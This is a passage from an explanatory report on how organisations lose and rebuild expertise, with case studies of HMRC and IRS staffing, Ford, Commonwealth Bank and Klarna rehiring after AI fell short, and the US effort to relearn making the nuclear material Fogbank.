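Yet the work shrank much less than HMRC had hoped, according to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024). Advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022–23 than in 2019–20, but each call took 21% longer, so their total time on calls fell by only 6%. One likely reason for the longer calls is that the easy questions moved online first and left advisers with the hard ones, much as automation left plant operators with the hard tasks in Bainbridge's account. When the auditors tested HMRC's digital assistant, about half of their questions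 would still have needed an adviser, including questions about tax on more than one job. Calls may also have taken longer because advisers became less efficient, or because callers who finally got through raised several problems at once.

Poor service also created more work. HMRC estimated that 72% of calls in 2023–24 resulted from its own failures and delays, from people checking on progress or from customers' mistakes, up from 65% in 2018–19. Someone whose letter goes unanswered for two months is likely to phone, which takes up an adviser who could have been answering letters. The auditors described a "declining spiral" of pressure and cuts. Callers who reached an adviser in 2023–24 had waited nearly 23 minutes on average, up from five minutes in 2018–19.

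HMRC responded by restricting phone services further. In 2023 it closed its self-assessment helpline for three months, which freed 350 staff for other work. In March 2024 it announced more closures, then reversed the decision a day later after protests. It also needed to cut its customer service staff by 14% in one year to stay within its budget, although it had cut only 9% over the previous four years. The auditors called this approach "too aggressive" and advised HMRC to plan staff cuts only once new services had taken effect and it could estimate the benefits with confidence. The Treasury then provided another £51 million for the phone lines, according to VATupdate (2024).

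HMRC's phone service has since improved. Only 66.4% of attempts to reach an adviser succeeded in 2023–24, according to Tax Adviser's *Technical Newsdesk* (2026). The figure rose to 85.1% in 2025–26, when HMRC met its phone target for the first time since 2017–18, according to *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* (2026) by ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. HMRC (2026) put it at 88.4% for April to July 2026, with an average wait of about 11 minutes. Calls to HMRC also fell from 38 million in 2022–23 to 29.1 million in 2025–26, probably partly because people used the app and online accounts more.

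The table shows how much work the remaining calls involve. Call numbers for the first three years are rough estimates based on total hours and average call length. The last row is a full-year projection, based on the assumption that the remaining months will resemble April to July.

| Period | Calls advisers answered | Average minutes per call | Hours advisers spent on calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 26 million | 11.4 | 5.0 million |
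| 2022–23 | 20 million | 13.8 | 4.7 million |
| 2023–24 | 16 million | just over 15 | 4.1 million |
| 2026–27, at the April–July rate | 17 million | 16.9 | 4.8 million |

Advisers now answer about a third fewer calls than in 2019–20 but spend almost as many hours on the phone. An employer that cut staff in proportion to calls would therefore cut far too many. In November 2025, the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs Overview 2024-25* noted that HMRC had still not achieved the savings it expected from digital services. HMRC had rated its capacity and capability as a "red" risk in March 2025.

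HMRC may also have lost expertise. When it checked a sample of calls and letters in 2023–24, advisers had not fully followed procedures in 34% of cases, although it judged 97% financially accurate. In a survey of 719 people, mostly tax agents, respondents gave HMRC an average of 3.97 out of 10 for getting things right in 2025–26, slightly less than the year before, and some criticised the accuracy of its advice. But people with complaints are more likely to answer such surveys, and advisers now handle harder questions, so they may make more mistakes even if they know as much as their predecessors did.

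### Who left the Internal Revenue Service

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost staff much faster, as part of the Trump administration's effort to shrink the whole federal workforce rather than because the agency expected to automate their work. It had about 102,000 employees at the start of 2025, when that effort began. By January 2026, 31,273 people, about 30% of the staff, had left or agreed to leave, according to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS.

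| How employees left | Number |
|---|---|
| Treasury deferred resignation offer, April 2025 | 17,115 |
| Government-wide deferred resignation offer, January 2025 | 4,528 |
| Third deferred resignation offer, autumn 2025 | 4 |
| Lump-sum payment of up to $25,000 | 1,622 |
| Other resignations, retirements and dismissals | 8,004 |

Through deferred resignation, the government paid employees to leave, which is the opposite of retention pay. They stopped work but kept their pay and benefits until at least the end of September 2025. Most departures were formally voluntary, but employees knew they might lose their jobs if they stayed. Those who left included 4,419 employees on probation who resigned or took an offer after receiving dismissal notices.

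Many of the others had skills that take a long time to acquire. The IRS lost about a third of its revenue agents, who audit taxpayers, and about a third of its tax examiners, who check returns. Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* reports that 3,864 agents and 5,001 examiners left. The IRS also lost 29% of its IT staff and 46% of its senior executives. Among employees aged 55 and over, 40% left, as did 43% of those under 25, some of whom might have replaced the departing experts.

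The IRS mostly hired people to answer the phones. Between September 2025 and January 2026, it filled 2,238 posts for phone representatives but only 49 for tax examiners, and 590 of these hires already worked there. Employers that let experts go cannot count on getting them back, even within a year. The IRS invited back 1,262 of the more than 21,000 people who had accepted deferred resignation, but only 422 had returned by January.

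Like HMRC in 2014, the IRS moved staff from other work to serve taxpayers in February 2026. It reassigned 1,173 people for 120 days, then extended most of the assignments by another 120. More than half came from senior grades, which often include supervisors and highly specialised technical staff, while phone representatives are normally in much lower grades. Using senior staff to make up for lost capacity meant that callers got an answer sooner, but some specialist work had to wait or go to other staff.

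### Whether AI could fill the gap

Officials used AI to argue that the cuts would do no harm, although AI had not prompted the cuts. In May 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee that he expected the IRS to improve tax collection "through smarter IT, through this AI boom", according to TechRadar's *IRS could use AI to replace workers after mass layoffs*. Steny Hoyer, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether any study showed that further cuts would not "sabotage collections". Bessent answered that collections would remain a priority, according to Thomson Reuters' *Bessent discusses vision for IRS tax reform with lawmakers*.

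The Treasury later published a list of its AI projects that leaves out sensitive ones. A search of that list for "collections" or "enforcement" at the IRS found nothing, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the internal list. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS had 43 projects for detecting fraud and unpaid tax in June 2025, of which 18 were in use.

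Most of these tools flag tax returns that look risky, and an IRS employee then decides whether to investigate. A better tool can save auditors from wasting time on honest taxpayers, but someone still has to do the audit. One official told GAO that the IRS might not use a new model for choosing returns to audit, because it might not have the staff to audit them. Losing auditors could also make the models worse, because the IRS trains the models on the results of past audits. Fewer audits mean less data, which matters most when a new tax law changes how people behave.

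The cuts also removed people who were building the IRS's AI. The agency's research unit lost 63 employees who spent all or part of their time on AI, many of whom designed or oversaw projects. The chief technology officer's AI team lost half its staff by May 2025 and paused or stopped supporting 10 of its 11 projects. The IRS had not worked out which AI skills it needed or how to replace those it had lost. It accepted all of GAO's recommendations and has begun training existing staff, which GAO expects to close some of the gap.

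AI might reduce the IRS's dependence on scarce experts in one area. Some of the software that handles its tax records is written in a 60-year-old programming language, and the agency is developing AI tools that explain the old code and draft a modern version. If these tools work, the IRS will need fewer people who know the old language. Until then it needs them, and someone has to check that the new code calculates the same tax.

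### The 2026 filing season

Most of the employees who left the IRS did so after the 2025 filing season, when most Americans submit their tax returns, so that season provides little evidence about the effects of the cuts. In June 2025, the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025), an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers, warned that the agency would have to hire and train thousands of people before the next season. Hussein (2026) reports in *IRS faces challenges in 2026 tax season due to jobs cuts* that the IRS had about 74,000 employees by the start of the 2026 season, and that the head of the service again predicted trouble for people who ran into problems with their returns.

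The season went better than expected for most taxpayers. The figures below come from the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026).

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual returns processed | 138.1 million | 138.6 million |
| Calls answered by staff | 12.4 million | 9.9 million |
| Average time on hold | 8 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Items awaiting manual processing | 9.0 million | 10.5 million |
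| Fully staffed local help centres | 102 | 42 |

Frank Bisignano, the chief executive of the IRS, said in April 2026 that there was "no staffing shortage here", as Government Executive reported in *Staff cuts, new rules and reassignments* (2026). The first row of the table supports his claim. Taxpayers filed 98% of individual returns electronically, and computers processed most of them without human help. The IRS also reprogrammed its systems in time for more than 100 changes to tax law, despite losing so many IT staff. But the automation that made this possible was mainly electronic filing and direct deposit of refunds, which the IRS had been expanding for years and already knew to be reliable.

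Newer technology did less well. The IRS's automated phone assistants completed only 17% of the calls they took, and 46% of callers transferred to a person. Contractors scanned 785,000 paper tax returns from individuals, far more than the year before, but this may only have postponed some of the work. IRS employees can correct certain problems as they enter a paper return by hand, but the contractors can't, so an employee has to deal with those problems later. The number of returns stuck partway through processing rose from 3.4 million to 5.4 million, although identity checks and other errors also hold up returns.

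Some of the decline in phone service was deliberate. The IRS lowered its target for answering calls on its main lines from 85% to 70% so that staff could spend more time on letters and other cases. This cut the hours they spent waiting for calls from more than a million to about 333,000. The Taxpayer Advocate Service had recommended the change. The backlog of amended returns fell from 2.6 million to 2.0 million, but the total amount of work waiting for staff grew.

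Other problems were older than the cuts. Identity theft victims' cases that the IRS closed between October 2025 and April 2026 had taken an average of 600 days, down from 676 days in the 2024 financial year, before the cuts. The employees who handle these cases need extensive special training, yet they spent 15% of their working hours answering phones during the 2026 season. Hiring more phone staff would let these employees return to identity theft cases.

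A successful filing season is also a poor test of whether the IRS has lost too many auditors, because audits happen after people file. If the agency hires enough phone representatives, waiting times could fall within months, as they did in Britain in 2015. New auditors would take longer to become useful, and the colleagues best able to teach them may have left. The IRS plans to reduce its staff by another 4,000 in the 2027 financial year, and in March 2026 a rule still limited it to hiring one person for every four who left. Under that rule, each phone representative it hires takes a place that could have gone to a trainee auditor.

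## Ford and other companies that rehired after AI fell short

Private companies have also had to bring people back after expecting too much of automation. In June 2026, executives at the American carmaker Ford said the company had relied too heavily on automated quality systems and had spent three years adding about 350 veteran engineers. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 job cuts in 2025 after its new phone bot disappointed, and the Swedish payments company Klarna returned people to customer service the same year. Ford's story attracted the most attention. Its executives did not say that the company had rehired engineers it had replaced with AI, although many headlines did.

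### What Ford's veteran engineers do

Charles Poon, Ford's vice-president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that Ford had "mistakenly" believed it could get a high-quality product by feeding its design requirements to AI. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers* also quotes him admitting that Ford had paid too little attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers. Design requirements leave out tacit knowledge, such as an engineer's memory of where a hose rubbed against the frame of an earlier truck.

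The veterans' main task is to find such faults before a design reaches the factory. They run mandatory weekly design reviews and have no daily production schedule to meet, according to Ford (2026), so they have less reason than a project's own engineers to approve a doubtful part. Ford had previously tended to find and fix problems on the factory floor, according to Moore's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality* (2026). The veterans also train younger engineers and improve the AI tools, partly by rebuilding the tools' training data.

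Many of the specialists were former employees and others came from suppliers, according to SupplyChainBrain. But in a later statement, which Rosenholtz published in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford said it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent", so some had never left. None of these accounts includes the number who left and returned.

Ford kept and expanded its AI inspection. One system uses ordinary smartphones to check hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line, and alerts a worker when something looks wrong. By June 2026 it had more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants, according to Rogelberg's *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (2026). Ford also added about 100,000 automated software tests, which engineers can repeat quickly after a late change, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires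 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*.

CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* reported that Ford's cameras had missed defects that experienced staff caught. But neither Poon nor Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, singled out the cameras in the remarks Bloomberg quoted. Cameras also catch different faults than design reviews do. A camera can detect a hose that isn't pushed fully into place, but it cannot show that a correctly fitted hose will crack after three winters.

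### Why Ford's earlier experts left

Poon said many of Ford's most experienced engineers had retired or left before the company put their knowledge into its AI systems. He was vague about why they left, according to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026). But Ford explained its main job cuts when it made them, and it did not blame AI.

In 2020, as part of an $11 billion restructuring, Ford offered retirement incentives to eligible American salaried employees, aiming to cut 1,400 jobs (Fox Business, *Ford looking to cut 1,400 US salaried jobs with retirement offers*). In August 2022 it cut 2,000 salaried employees and 1,000 contract workers, including engineers who worked on combustion engines. A month earlier, its chief executive, Jim Farley, had said, "We have skills that don't work anymore" (Krisher, 2022, *Ford is cutting 3,000 jobs in bid to lower costs*). Ford cut several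 hundred more salaried jobs in June 2023, mostly in engineering (Michigan Public, 2023, *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost*). In both years, the company wanted to reduce costs while it moved to electric vehicles.

The retirement offer was the most likely of these cuts to remove long experience, because only people near the end of their careers could accept it. The later cuts resembled early exit in one way, since Ford let combustion engineers go in expectation of a new technology that then paid off more slowly than it had hoped. Figures in *Ford Earnings* (Whiston, 2026) imply that Ford's electric vehicle division still lost about $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These cuts differed from early exit because electric vehicles were a new product and could not do an engineer's job.

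The dates also make it unlikely that Ford replaced its engineers with AI and then hired them back. It began adding veterans in about 2023. The Mary Sue's *Ford Is Quietly Rehiring Hundreds of Veteran Engineers* dates Galhotra's remark that Ford was "deploying AI across the entire industrial system" to October 2025. Ford was therefore recruiting veterans and expanding AI at the same time. It had probably lost most of its experts for other reasons and hoped that AI would make up for their absence. Its experience is good evidence that the tools could not do so, but weak evidence that expected automation drives experts away.

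Ford did not reverse its job cuts. It has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, according to The Next Web, so it added roughly one veteran for every 15 jobs lost. A few experts may be enough to review other people's designs. Ford could also find them fairly easily, because people with the right experience were still working for suppliers or had retired recently. But recruiting from suppliers can leave those companies short of experienced staff.

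### Whether the veterans improved Ford's cars

Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, according to Rogelberg. In 2025 it issued 153 recalls, more than any other carmaker (ArcaMax, 2026). In June 2026, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in the Initial Quality Study by the research company JD Power, up from tenth the year before.

The study counts the problems that owners report in their first 90 days with a new car. Owners of new Fords reported 152 problems per 100 vehicles (JD Power, 2026), which Ford says was 41 fewer than the year before. The average for all brands fell by 17, from 192 to 175, so Ford went from about average to well ahead. If Ford had only matched the industry's improvement, its count would have fallen by about two-fifths as much.

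The score is also a poor measure of the veterans' work. It counts features that annoy owners as well as parts that break, and better cupholders contributed most to the industry's improvement. Ford's biggest gain was in infotainment, the screens and software that control music, maps and phone connections. It did 11 points better than average in that category, nearly half of its total lead of 23. Ford credits software improvements for this gain, which probably owed more to software testing than to veterans reviewing mechanical parts.

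Ford made several other changes in the same period. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, suppliers and quality under one manager. It replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas and involved suppliers earlier in design, which it credits with cutting problems at new-model launches by 30% in a year. Galhotra called the veterans "at the heart" of the turnaround, but Ford has not published a comparison of models they reviewed with models they did not, which would be the best way to separate their contribution from the effects of the other changes.

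Ford says its warranty costs fell by $500 million in 2025, and Whiston judged in October 2026 that the company was controlling them well. Recalls have been slower to improve. By late June 2026 Ford had issued 51, a lower rate than in 2025, but they covered more than 11 million vehicles. Galhotra argues that recalls lag behind improvements in quality, and the evidence partly supports this. More than 75% of the customers affected by recalls own older models, according to UAW-Ford (2026), a joint publication of the company and its main union. A design review in 2025 cannot fix a truck built in 2019. If the reviews work, cars designed since 2023 should need fewer recalls as they age, but most of them are still too new to judge.

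### Commonwealth Bank's phone bot

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced plans to cut 45 customer service jobs because it had introduced a voice bot to handle phone calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

Even the bank's own figure seems too small to justify the cuts. Split among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine each per working day. British tax advisers now spend about 17 minutes on an average call. At that length, nine calls would fill only a third of a day, and a bank's calls are probably shorter. The 45 employees may have had other duties that the bot also reduced, but the bank did not say so.

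The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Under Australian law, a job is redundant only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do it, so the bank had to defend its claim about the workload. In August the bank admitted that it had not adequately considered all the relevant factors and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised and let the employees keep their jobs, move to another role in the bank, or leave.

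The bank reversed its decision within weeks, before it could lose much capacity or expertise. Canada's pay advisors had also been given notice, but many had found other work by the time Phoenix was in trouble. A dispute procedure that makes an employer show its figures before people leave can therefore keep some workers from leaving too early. It helps only if the employer's error is already visible, as the bank's was from the number of calls. Staff would have found it harder to prove that the bank would need their judgement in two years.

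### Klarna's partial return to human service

Klarna cut back on human workers more gradually. In 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Boing Boing's *Ford rehires hundreds of "graybeard" engineers after AI shortcomings* cites this claim as an example of corporate hype. Most of the agents worked for outside contractors, so Klarna could use fewer of them without dismissing its own employees. It had also largely stopped hiring and let its workforce shrink as people left.

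In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that this had lowered the quality of service. He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. Klarna began a small trial to have remote workers, such as students and people in rural areas, answer customers during flexible hours.

Klarna continued to automate most of its customer service after finding that some customers still needed a person. In November 2025 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before its supposed return to human agents, and that its workforce had fallen below 3,000, from about 5,500 in 2022. Companies can automate most of the work and keep people for the rest when new agents need little training and the difficult cases are easy to recognise. This is harder when an assistant confidently gives a wrong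 answer about a refund, because the customer may not know to ask for a person.

### How often companies rehire

Surveys suggest that companies often regret replacing people with AI, but employment records show that few laid-off workers return. In the table, the Robert Half and Gartner results come from TechSpot, and the Visier result comes from Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking*. Robert Half is a recruitment company, Gartner is a research company, and Visier and Orgvue sell workforce software.

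| Source | Who or what it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orgvue survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 senior decision-makers | 39% had made staff redundant because of AI; 55% of those said they had made wrong decisions about it |
| Robert Half survey | 2,000 hiring managers | About 29% of companies had rehired for the same roles they had eliminated |
| Gartner survey, October 2025 | 321 customer service leaders | 20% had reduced staff because of AI |
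| Visier records | 2.4 million employees at 142 companies | About 5.3% of laid-off workers returned to the same employer |

The Orgvue survey measures regret, so a manager who wishes the company had kept two people out of 50 can truthfully admit to a wrong decision and still rehire nobody. Multiplying the survey's two percentages shows that about 21% of all the decision-makers reported regret over AI redundancies, so a headline that quotes only the 55% makes regret sound more common than it is.

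Robert Half's 29% and Visier's 5.3% can both be right because Robert Half asked about companies, while Visier counted workers. A company that lays off 100 workers and brings back one has rehired, but only 1% of the workers it laid off have returned. If each laid-off worker independently had a 5.3% chance of returning, a company that laid off six people would have a 28% chance of taking back at least one, and a company that laid off 20 would have a 66% chance.

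The two also count different events. Visier counts only people who return to the same employer. If a company lays off an accountant and later hires a different one to do the same job, it has reversed the cut, but Visier records no rehire. Klarna's contractors would be missing too, because they were never on its payroll, and Commonwealth Bank's employees would not count if they never left. The 5.3% therefore does not measure how many job cuts employers reversed.

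The Visier figure, however, covers layoffs for any reason. An employer may take someone back because orders have recovered or another employee has resigned. The rate had been fairly stable since 2018, years before companies began to cite generative AI for layoffs, so most of these returns were probably unrelated to AI. It has risen recently, but Andrea Derler of Visier told Axios that the cause is hard to identify. The records also cover only past rehires, and someone laid off in the last few months has had little time to return.

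Even a single rehiring can be hard to classify. An executive writing in Fortune (2026) described laying off and later rehiring an experienced employee while the company changed from a software consultancy into an AI business. The executive had underestimated how well existing skills could adapt to the new business. AI prompted the change of business, but it had not taken over the employee's work and then failed at it. A survey respondent might still call this the reversal of an AI layoff.

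Managers in the Robert Half survey gave reasons that match Ford's experience. About 40% said that AI could not replace institutional knowledge, and 38% had underestimated how much human quality control it would need. These answers help explain what went wrong, but they depend on managers' honesty and memory. A manager who cut jobs after misjudging demand may prefer to blame the software. Robert Half also earns money when companies recruit, and Careerminds, which has published its own survey on rehiring after AI layoffs, sells support for people who lose their jobs. These commercial interests are a reason to check how each company worded its questions and chose its respondents.

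Forrester, another research company, predicted in late 2025 that employers would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they had attributed to AI. Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had cut customer service jobs would refill those jobs under new titles. Both are forecasts rather than counts of actual reversals, though they can look like further evidence when news reports place them beside survey results. Forrester also expected many of the new jobs to go to cheaper workers abroad. An employer that does this restores its capacity but may not recover the knowledge of the people it let go, and beginners at home still have fewer entry-level jobs.

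### Job cuts that have held

News reports probably exaggerate how often AI-related cuts fail, because a public reversal makes a good story and companies whose cuts work have little reason to announce it. In the Robert Half survey, about 71% of companies had not rehired for the roles they had eliminated. Many have probably found that they can manage without those roles, though some may have eliminated very few, and others may be living with worse service or waiting for the budget to recruit.

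IgniteTech, an American software company, made one of the largest cuts. Its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, replaced nearly 80% of the staff in 2023 and early 2024, after many of them resisted his demand that they use AI. Fortune (2025) described "extraordinary results", and Vaughan said that he would do it again. He admitted that the change had been very difficult and that for a time people at the company were very unsure of its position.

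Vaughan recruited new people who wanted to use AI, including a chief AI officer to whom every division eventually reported. IgniteTech therefore shows that a software company can survive losing most of its experienced staff if it can hire others quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can do the work without skilled people. The reported results also come mainly from Vaughan himself, who described them less than two years after the cuts.

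Klarna is better evidence that automation itself can let a company keep a smaller workforce. A year and a half after its introduction, Klarna's assistant was handling more work, and bringing back some human agents had not reversed the decline in staff. But customer service agents can be trained quickly, so Klarna could cut too far and then correct the mistake, whereas Ford had to recruit people who had already spent decades designing cars.

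## Relearning how to make Fogbank, a nuclear weapons material

Ford found its veteran engineers fairly easily. The US government had a harder task in 2000, when it decided to resume making a material called Fogbank after a break of about ten years. Almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left because production had ended, not because of automation. Fogbank is therefore not evidence of early exit, but it gives some idea of how long it takes and how much it costs to rebuild lost expertise.

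Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on submarine-launched missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the country's warheads, needed new Fogbank to make the W76 last another 20 to 30 years.

### What was left in 2000

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* dates the closure of the Fogbank factory to 1989, when the last W76 was completed, while NNSA says it decided in the early 1990s to end production and dismantle the factory. At the time, nobody planned to refurbish the W76, so the agency had no obvious reason to keep the skill of making Fogbank.

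According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit of two warhead programmes, NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. The only old facility left was a pilot plant that could make small quantities for tests.

NNSA rejected part of this account. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied having lost the recipe but accepted that retirements had made the work harder. According to The War Zone, Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the W76's nuclear components, wrote in a history it published in 2009 that most of the original staff were "no longer available" and that the new team had reconstructed the process from historical records. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because NNSA evidently had enough written information to attempt the process but not to make it work.

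### A good plan that NNSA did not carry out

From the start, in 2000, NNSA listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute that was easier to make. GAO concluded that NNSA had not carried out any part of this plan effectively.

The agency thought two years of trial production would be enough to relearn the process, so it aimed to open the factory in March 2005, but it opened about a year late. The Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, so it was short of people who had recently managed such a project. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and it disagreed with NNSA about which safety rules applied. The manager of the W76 programme, who needed the factory to open on time,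 had no authority over its construction.

Staff practised in the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, until NNSA moved the money to programmes it considered more urgent. NNSA paid for more work in 2004, when it could see that the factory would be late. The staff then discovered that certain techniques greatly affected the material's quality, something the original workers may well have known. With more practice, they might have learned more before the factory opened.

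NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. The Navy also preferred a material that had already worked in nuclear tests, and computer simulations could not yet show that a substitute would behave the same way. Yet in its review of its first warhead refurbishment, which had run about two years late, NNSA warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

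In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished W76 was due, NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories, but still missed the deadline.

| Step | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| New factory opens | March 2005 | about March 2006 |
| Factory makes usable Fogbank | about March 2007 | spring 2008 |
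| First refurbished warhead | September 2007 | September 2008 |
| Navy starts replacing old warheads | April 2008 | after May 2009 |

The planned date for usable Fogbank assumes that the factory opened on time and needed the full two years. The last date is based on the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work* (2009), which cites a *Los Angeles Times* story that the Navy had not yet received any refurbished warheads. By August 2009, NNSA was saying that Fogbank was no longer delaying deliveries.

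Eight years passed between the decision to make Fogbank again and the first successful production, but only about two of those years came after the factory opened, so NNSA had estimated the relearning time fairly well. If the factory had opened on schedule, the agency might have solved the problem by September 2007. Without the emergency effort, though, it might have needed longer than two years, so the estimate may have been a little optimistic.

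### What it cost

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, about 2% of the $3.1 billion that NNSA expected the W76 programme to cost in 2009. NNSA spent $22 million of this solving the production problems and $23 million developing a substitute after all. The other $24 million kept an idle assembly plant in Texas ready for a year and maintained the skills of the technicians who would assemble the warheads.

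Rebuilding the expertise cost more than $69 million in total, because that figure covers only the overrun. It excludes work that NNSA had always planned to pay for, such as the factory, and the Navy's trouble replacing ageing parts of old warheads while it waited. To catch up, NNSA planned to refurbish more warheads each year than it had originally intended, so any further problem would have caused a bigger delay.

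Keeping the experts might not have been cheaper. If ten specialists had cost $200,000 each a year, retaining them through the ten-year break would have cost $20 million, close to what NNSA later spent on fixing production. They would also have needed a plant to practise in, but they might have saved some of the money spent on the substitute and the idle assembly plant. It would have been hard to decide whether to keep them without knowing that the government would want Fogbank again.

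### The new Fogbank was too pure

The new factory's Fogbank was too pure. The original had contained an impurity that it needed to work properly in the warhead, so NNSA had to change the process to make the new material equally impure.

The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they had not recorded it as essential or controlled the amount. Some of their batches had also failed, and they did not know why. The new team worked out how much of the impurity the material needed and began to monitor it.

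Workers can often demonstrate tacit knowledge that they cannot describe. A baker, for example, can let an apprentice feel well-kneaded dough. But the makers of Fogbank could not have taught anyone that the impurity mattered, because they did not know it themselves. Even complete records of what they believed, or long interviews before they retired, would have left it out. The old process preserved the impurity by accident, as long as nobody changed the process.

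For the same reason, the impurity is weak evidence about the harm of losing people. Even if the whole original staff had moved to the new factory, they would probably have made Fogbank that was too pure. They might have found the cause sooner, since they would have remembered earlier failures and noticed what had changed. The techniques that staff discovered in the pilot plant are a better example of the ordinary know-how an organisation loses when its experts leave.

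In *Chasing Fogbank*, Desmond (2016) told software developers the story as a warning that documentation cannot capture everything. For example, a program may work only because another program happens to respond slowly, and fail when someone replaces the slow program with a faster one.

Automating office work can cause the same trouble, because designers usually start from the official steps. Suppose a bank clerk phones every loan applicant's employer to confirm the applicant's salary. The calls also expose fake employers, but no manual lists this as a purpose, and the clerk may never have thought about it. Software that reads salaries from payslips confirms them faster but doesn't catch fake employers.

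### Can people forget how to build the bomb?

In 1995, years before the trouble with Fogbank, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh argued in a sociology journal that a country could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons altogether. They summarised the argument for the public that year in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

They were disputing the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They agreed that textbook physics would survive, but argued that designing and building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which exists only in people. If the last designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention.

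Their main evidence was that countries with detailed information about the first American bomb still took a long time to copy it. A spy gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a full description in 1945, but Soviet scientists needed four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on that project.

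The need for tacit knowledge explains only part of these delays. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which must have taken some of the four years. Their interviews with American weapons designers are more direct evidence of its importance. The designers insisted that their computer programs, some with up to a million lines of code, could not replace human judgement. The United States then had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as they retired or left.

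Critics reply that later teams can rediscover lost skills if someone funds the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi never denied this, so the disagreement is mostly about how much rediscovery would cost. They held that reinvention would be much harder than most people thought, though they did not rule out that someone taking short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

The Fogbank case partly supports both sides. NNSA struggled to reproduce a material it had made before, but it succeeded. It had advantages that a country starting again after disarmament might lack, including a pilot plant, some records and old warheads that still contained the original material.

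*Curating the Stockpile*, by the pro-disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, concluded from the Los Alamos history that NNSA had only needed to give Fogbank some emphasis. Supporters of new warheads had cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason the government could not refurbish old ones indefinitely. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the audit as evidence of poor planning and management. Everyone involved had an interest in making the loss look large or small. The audit does support the complaint about management, but Code Blue gave Fogbank plenty of emphasis in 2007 and still could not deliver it in six months.

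In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats tacit knowledge as one part of a larger system that supports nuclear weapons. Ritchie argues that to make disarmament hard to reverse, a country must also dismantle the institutions, materials and other skills that support its weapons, and change how people think about them. Rebuilding a weapons capability also takes more than tacit knowledge. NNSA could not restore Fogbank just by teaching a few people the process, because it also had to build a factory and settle its safety rules.

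Sometimes an organisation can manage without recovering the skill. NNSA had also stopped making a plastic used in another weapon, the B61 bomb. It spent $11 million on a replacement that did not work, then reused plastic from bombs it was dismantling. It could do this only because the military had dropped an outdated requirement, and it finished on schedule only because the government had cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds.

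### How far Fogbank resembles work exposed to AI

Most occupations exposed to AI should be easier to rebuild than Fogbank production. NNSA was the only American producer of Fogbank, so it had no competitor to recruit from, and secrecy limited whom it could ask for help. An accountancy firm that loses its experts can hire from other firms, and new accountants can learn much of the work from textbooks and courses, without a special factory. NNSA's $69 million is therefore a poor guide to the cost of rebuilding an accounts department.

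Nobody had produced Fogbank at full scale for more than a decade, whereas an occupation that loses half its workers still has the other half, who practise every day and can teach. This protection weakens if all the employers in an occupation stop training newcomers, as the ten railway companies did.

NNSA had it easier in one respect. Although it had lost much of its ability to make Fogbank, it could still tell good batches from bad, so it found the faulty ones before they went into finished warheads. An employer that loses both abilities may not realise for years that it has anything to relearn.

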